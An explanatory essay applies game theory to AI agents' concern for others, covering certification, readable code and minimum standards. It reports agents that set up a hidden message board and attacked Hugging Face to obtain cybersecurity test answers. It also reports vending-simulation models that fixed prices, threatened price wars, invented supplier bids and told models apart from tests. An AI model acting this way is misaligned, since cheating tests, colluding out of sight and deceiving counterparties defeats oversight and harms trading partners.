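These strategic gains depend on the rival knowing the agent's aims. Fershtman and Judd consider that assumption reasonable for managers, whose contracts seldom change and whose incentives become clear through repeated dealings. But the owner of an AI agent can privately rewrite its prompt between two sales.

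Suppose the rival expects a selfish opponent and sells 4 units regardless. An agent with an α of −1 then sells 6 and earns 12, one with an α of 1/2 sells 3 and earns 15, and a selfish one sells 4 and earns 16. When the rival can't see an agent's aims, making the agent anything other than selfish only lowers its earnings. The agent with an α of 1/2 still earns more than the 11.5 it would earn if the rival could see its aims, but only until the rival learns them from its behaviour.

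Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya's *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) models agents with various preferences who meet in random pairs. An agent acts on its preferences, and its actual payoff determines whether those preferences spread. For AI agents, spreading could mean that users switch to the models that earn the most. If agents can't see each other's preferences, any stable outcome must be an equilibrium between selfish players, which in a prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. If they can, a stable outcome must give agents the highest payoff they can get by acting alike.

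With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, everyone earns 1 if everyone defects. If agents can see each other's kind, a new kind can cooperate with its own and defect against the others. It earns 3 from its own kind and 1 from the others, so it spreads. An agent that cooperates with everyone earns 0 from each defector and dies out. Visibility therefore favours agents whose cooperation depends on whom they meet, and a fixed α towards everyone cannot describe such agents.

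The new agents also have to recognise one another reliably. A selfish agent that passed as one of them would earn 5 in each encounter with them. People often rely on reputation to expose such impostors, but Anthropic observes that agents enter markets with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

### When like meets like

Concern for others can survive even when it is invisible, provided that considerate agents meet one another more often than selfish agents meet them. Write σ for the difference:

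σ = (the chance that a considerate agent meets a considerate one) − (the chance that a selfish agent does).

Suppose considerate agents always cooperate in the same prisoner's dilemma and selfish ones always defect. When considerate agents are rare, they earn about 3σ on average and selfish agents earn about 1, so the considerate ones spread if σ is above 1/3. When selfish agents are rare, they earn about 5 − 4σ and considerate agents earn 3, so the selfish ones die out if σ is above 1/2. If σ is between 1/3 and 1/2, the two kinds coexist.

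Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull generalised this in *Homo Moralis* (2013). They found that when preferences are hidden, the ones that resist newcomers belong to an agent that maximises

(1 − κ) × (its payoff given what the other does) + κ × (its payoff if the other did the same as it does),

with κ equal to σ. Such an agent gives some weight to the question of what would happen if everyone acted as it does. This differs from putting weight on the other's payoff. In this game, it cooperates with a defector if κ is above 1/3 and with a cooperator if κ is above 1/2, while the corresponding thresholds for α are 1/4 and 2/3. If agents meet at random, σ is 0 and only selfish behaviour survives.

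A considerate model can be very popular without raising σ. If 90 percent of users deploy it and a platform pairs agents at random, considerate and selfish agents alike meet a considerate partner 90 percent of the time. The selfish agents earn 4.6 on average and the considerate ones 2.7. To protect the considerate agents, the platform would have to let them find one another.

Unlike a user, the developer of a popular model sets the disposition of many copies at once. Suppose its model acts for a share s of users and all other agents defect. Its users earn 3s on average if its copies cooperate with everyone, and 1 if its copies defect. Cooperation is therefore better for its users once the developer serves more than a third of all users. In the market with two sellers, giving rivals half weight pays once the model serves about 73 percent of sellers, though at the buyers' expense. In both cases,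 an individual user would still gain by telling their own copy to be selfish.

### One selfish agent in a cooperative group

One user who makes their agent selfish can ruin cooperation for the rest. Suppose five agents have 10 points each and can put them into a pot that doubles and is then split equally. If all five contribute everything, each ends up with 20. If one keeps its points, it ends up with 26 and the others with 16.

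If the other agents each contribute the average of what their four counterparts gave in the previous round, their contributions fall from 10 to 7.5 and then to 5.6, and by the tenth round they are below 1. Agents with an α above 3/8 would keep contributing, but their users would see the selfish agent earn 10 points more each round and might switch to it. If everyone switches, each user gets only 10. In Tewolde and colleagues' simulation without a rule to support cooperation, switching similarly drove out the one model that often cooperated.

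Excluding the selfish agent from the pot would give the other four 20 each again. But somebody has to detect and exclude it, and the Centre for Human Progress notes that punishing a defector usually leaves the punisher worse off. Among AI agents, the designer decides who takes that loss. If the platform excluded the free-rider itself, considerate agents would not have to choose between taking the loss and tolerating the free-rider.

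### Loyalty to the user

An owner who loses 4.5 because their agent was considerate to a competitor could fairly complain that the agent was disloyal. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes problems of control, where an agent doesn't act as its own principal would want, from problems of cooperation, where the agents work badly together. Raising α may reduce problems of cooperation while creating problems of control.

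Developers' terms can obscure the conflict between loyalty to the user and impartiality. Anthropic reported high scores for "prosocial traits" when it released Claude Opus 4.8, and gave acting in the user's best interest as an example. That trait is loyalty, so a high score for it is weak evidence of how the model treats the other side in a negotiation.

Users can also undo a developer's choice by exaggerating how much their own payoff matters. If an agent believes that its user's payoff matters k times as much as it really does, its effective weight on others falls from α to α / k. For example, if a seller convinces an agent with an α of 1/2 that each dollar of profit is worth three dollars to the business, the agent acts as if its α were 1/6. Rules that make agents report honestly to a mechanism don't prevent this, because the user has lied to the agent.

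Exaggeration can also backfire. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) gives a toy example in which an AI agent helps a user write an email but is reluctant to put humour in professional messages. The user can overcome this by overstating how much they want humour. But if the user doesn't know that the agent could have combined humour with professionalism, exaggerating may lead to a worse email than honesty would have. Similarly, a seller's agent that believed an inflated profit figure might reject a compromise that its owner would have liked.

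### What training does to dispositions

Developers may unintentionally change how agents treat others. According to Anderson, multi-agent training that rewards each agent for its apparent contribution to a group's success could encourage it to free-ride, claim credit for others' work or hide its own work so that nobody else can claim it. Training agents to compete could make them exploitative.

Training agents to work under another agent's direction could make them too deferential. In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test set up a hidden message board and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test's answers. OpenAI believes such training was an important reason the agents deferred to one another. But Anderson points out that the agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so deference may explain only part of what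 happened.

The best-documented case of competitive training involves two versions of Claude. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in withstanding hostile agents. The company found that this training contributed to dishonesty and other bad behaviour, and left it out for Opus 4.8. The table shows how much money each model had after starting with $500 and running a simulated vending business for a year.

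| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |

Andon Labs, which runs the simulation, found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 and accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. The change in training may not explain the whole difference in earnings. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it had to condense its memory more than twice as often, and Andon Labs suspects it forgot useful information. The 27 percent gap at high effort is probably a better guide to the cost of the change, although the models also differ in other ways.

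Some of the bad behaviour persisted after Anthropic removed the training, although Anderson writes that it disappeared. Andon Labs no longer found the deceptive tactics of earlier models, but Opus 4.8 still fixed prices in some runs and often threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. When the older Sonnet 4.5 declined to do something unethical, it often cited ethics, whereas Opus 4.8 seemed to be avoiding the consequences. A model that behaves well for that reason may behave worse when it expects nobody to check.

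An agent can also be easy to cheat without being considerate. A fully impartial agent that counted a scammer's gains like anyone else's would see no loss in sending the scammer money, but Opus 4.8 was more likely just fooled. A developer could train an agent to detect fraud and bargain hard without teaching it to lie. Anthropic said it was working on this, but its next models did not fully achieve it. Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5 again negotiated deceptively, lying about a cheaper offer from another distributor, and that it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 then set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids. The lies may not have caused the high earnings, since Opus 5 was also more capable, but a business that compared only balances would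 have had no reason to avoid Opus 5.

### Certified dispositions

Huang and colleagues want developers to find ways to certify to other parties that an agent is cooperative. A tester would have to estimate α from the agent's behaviour, and the agent may know it is being tested. In results included in Anthropic's system card, the UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 could reliably distinguish the institute's tests from real use when asked. It could also distinguish records of real use from artificial copies of the same tasks with 79 percent accuracy, up from 68 percent for Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that such awareness affected the model's behaviour only modestly, but a certificate would give developers and users a new reason to want agents that behave better in tests than in real use.

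The certificate would also have to cover the prompt, since the same model can be selfish under one prompt and impartial under another. A platform could run the agents itself and reject any prompt that the tester hadn't seen. Users might object, because prompts can contain private information such as the lowest price they would accept.

Even an accurate certificate can harm the agent's owner. In the quantity market, an agent with an α of 1/2 earns 15 if its selfish rival doesn't know its disposition and 11.5 if the rival does. The certificate helps if the agent is considerate only towards other certified agents, because it then earns 17.6 with them and 16 with everyone else. But competitors could use the same arrangement to run an effective cartel, so a certificate should state whom the agent is considerate to, and a regulator should be wary of any that lists only competitors.

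### Readable code and binding commitments

Agents might not need to know each other's α if they could read each other's code. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player then switches to a different program, that player gets at most 1, so even selfish players have no reason to switch.

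This solution is fragile, because a single extra space in one program would make both defect. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate, which doesn't require identical text. Language-model agents are much harder to analyse. Two agents could confirm that they run the same model with the same prompt, but nobody can yet predict what a model will do by examining its billions of parameters. An agent that reads another's prompt may also find text written to manipulate it.

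A binding commitment is simpler, since the owner fixes in advance what the agent will do or care about and can't change it later. The commitment has to be enforceable, because an owner can gain by breaking it. If both owners announce an α of 1/2 and one secretly switches to a selfish agent while the other still expects cooperation, the cheater earns 18.4 instead of 17.6.

Delegating to an agent may work as a commitment. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people cooperated more when autonomous agents played for them, probably because people who have delegated can't react emotionally to what others do and change course midway. In one of these experiments, however, participants' earnings were very unequal and most said they would rather play for themselves. Such users may want to override their agents, but the benefit depends on their not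 being able to do so.

Owners can also commit to aggression. An owner who could visibly bind an agent to sell 6 units would earn 18 against a selfish rival. If both owners did this at the same time, the price would fall to zero and neither would earn anything. A platform that offers binding commitments should therefore restrict which ones it accepts, or at least let owners withdraw commitments that conflict.

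### Minimum standards

A platform or a legislature could instead require every agent to give others a minimum of consideration. This removes the owners' dilemma, since nobody can gain by deploying an agent below the minimum. But the rule has to specify who those others are. If both sellers' agents had to give weight only to each other, their owners would gain at the buyers' expense. If they had to give the buyers the same weight, total welfare would rise, but the owners would earn less than with selfish agents and would probably oppose the rule.

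A standard for conduct is easier to enforce than one for α. An operator can check whether an agent invented a supplier's bid or refused a refund it owed without working out how much the agent cares about suppliers or customers. If all sellers face the same checks, an honest agent loses less business to dishonest ones. But such a standard covers only what the operator can observe. It leaves out hidden effort and other unobserved conduct, which might be why developers want considerate agents.

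Who has authority over the agents also matters. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) sorts multi-agent systems into governance tiers and treats agents under a single authority separately. The operator of the cluster that Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa share could require all four agents to use the same model and an approved prompt. In an open marketplace, owners who dislike a platform's standard can move their agents to a platform with a weaker standard, so the operator may need other platforms to adopt the same minimum, or a law that requires it.
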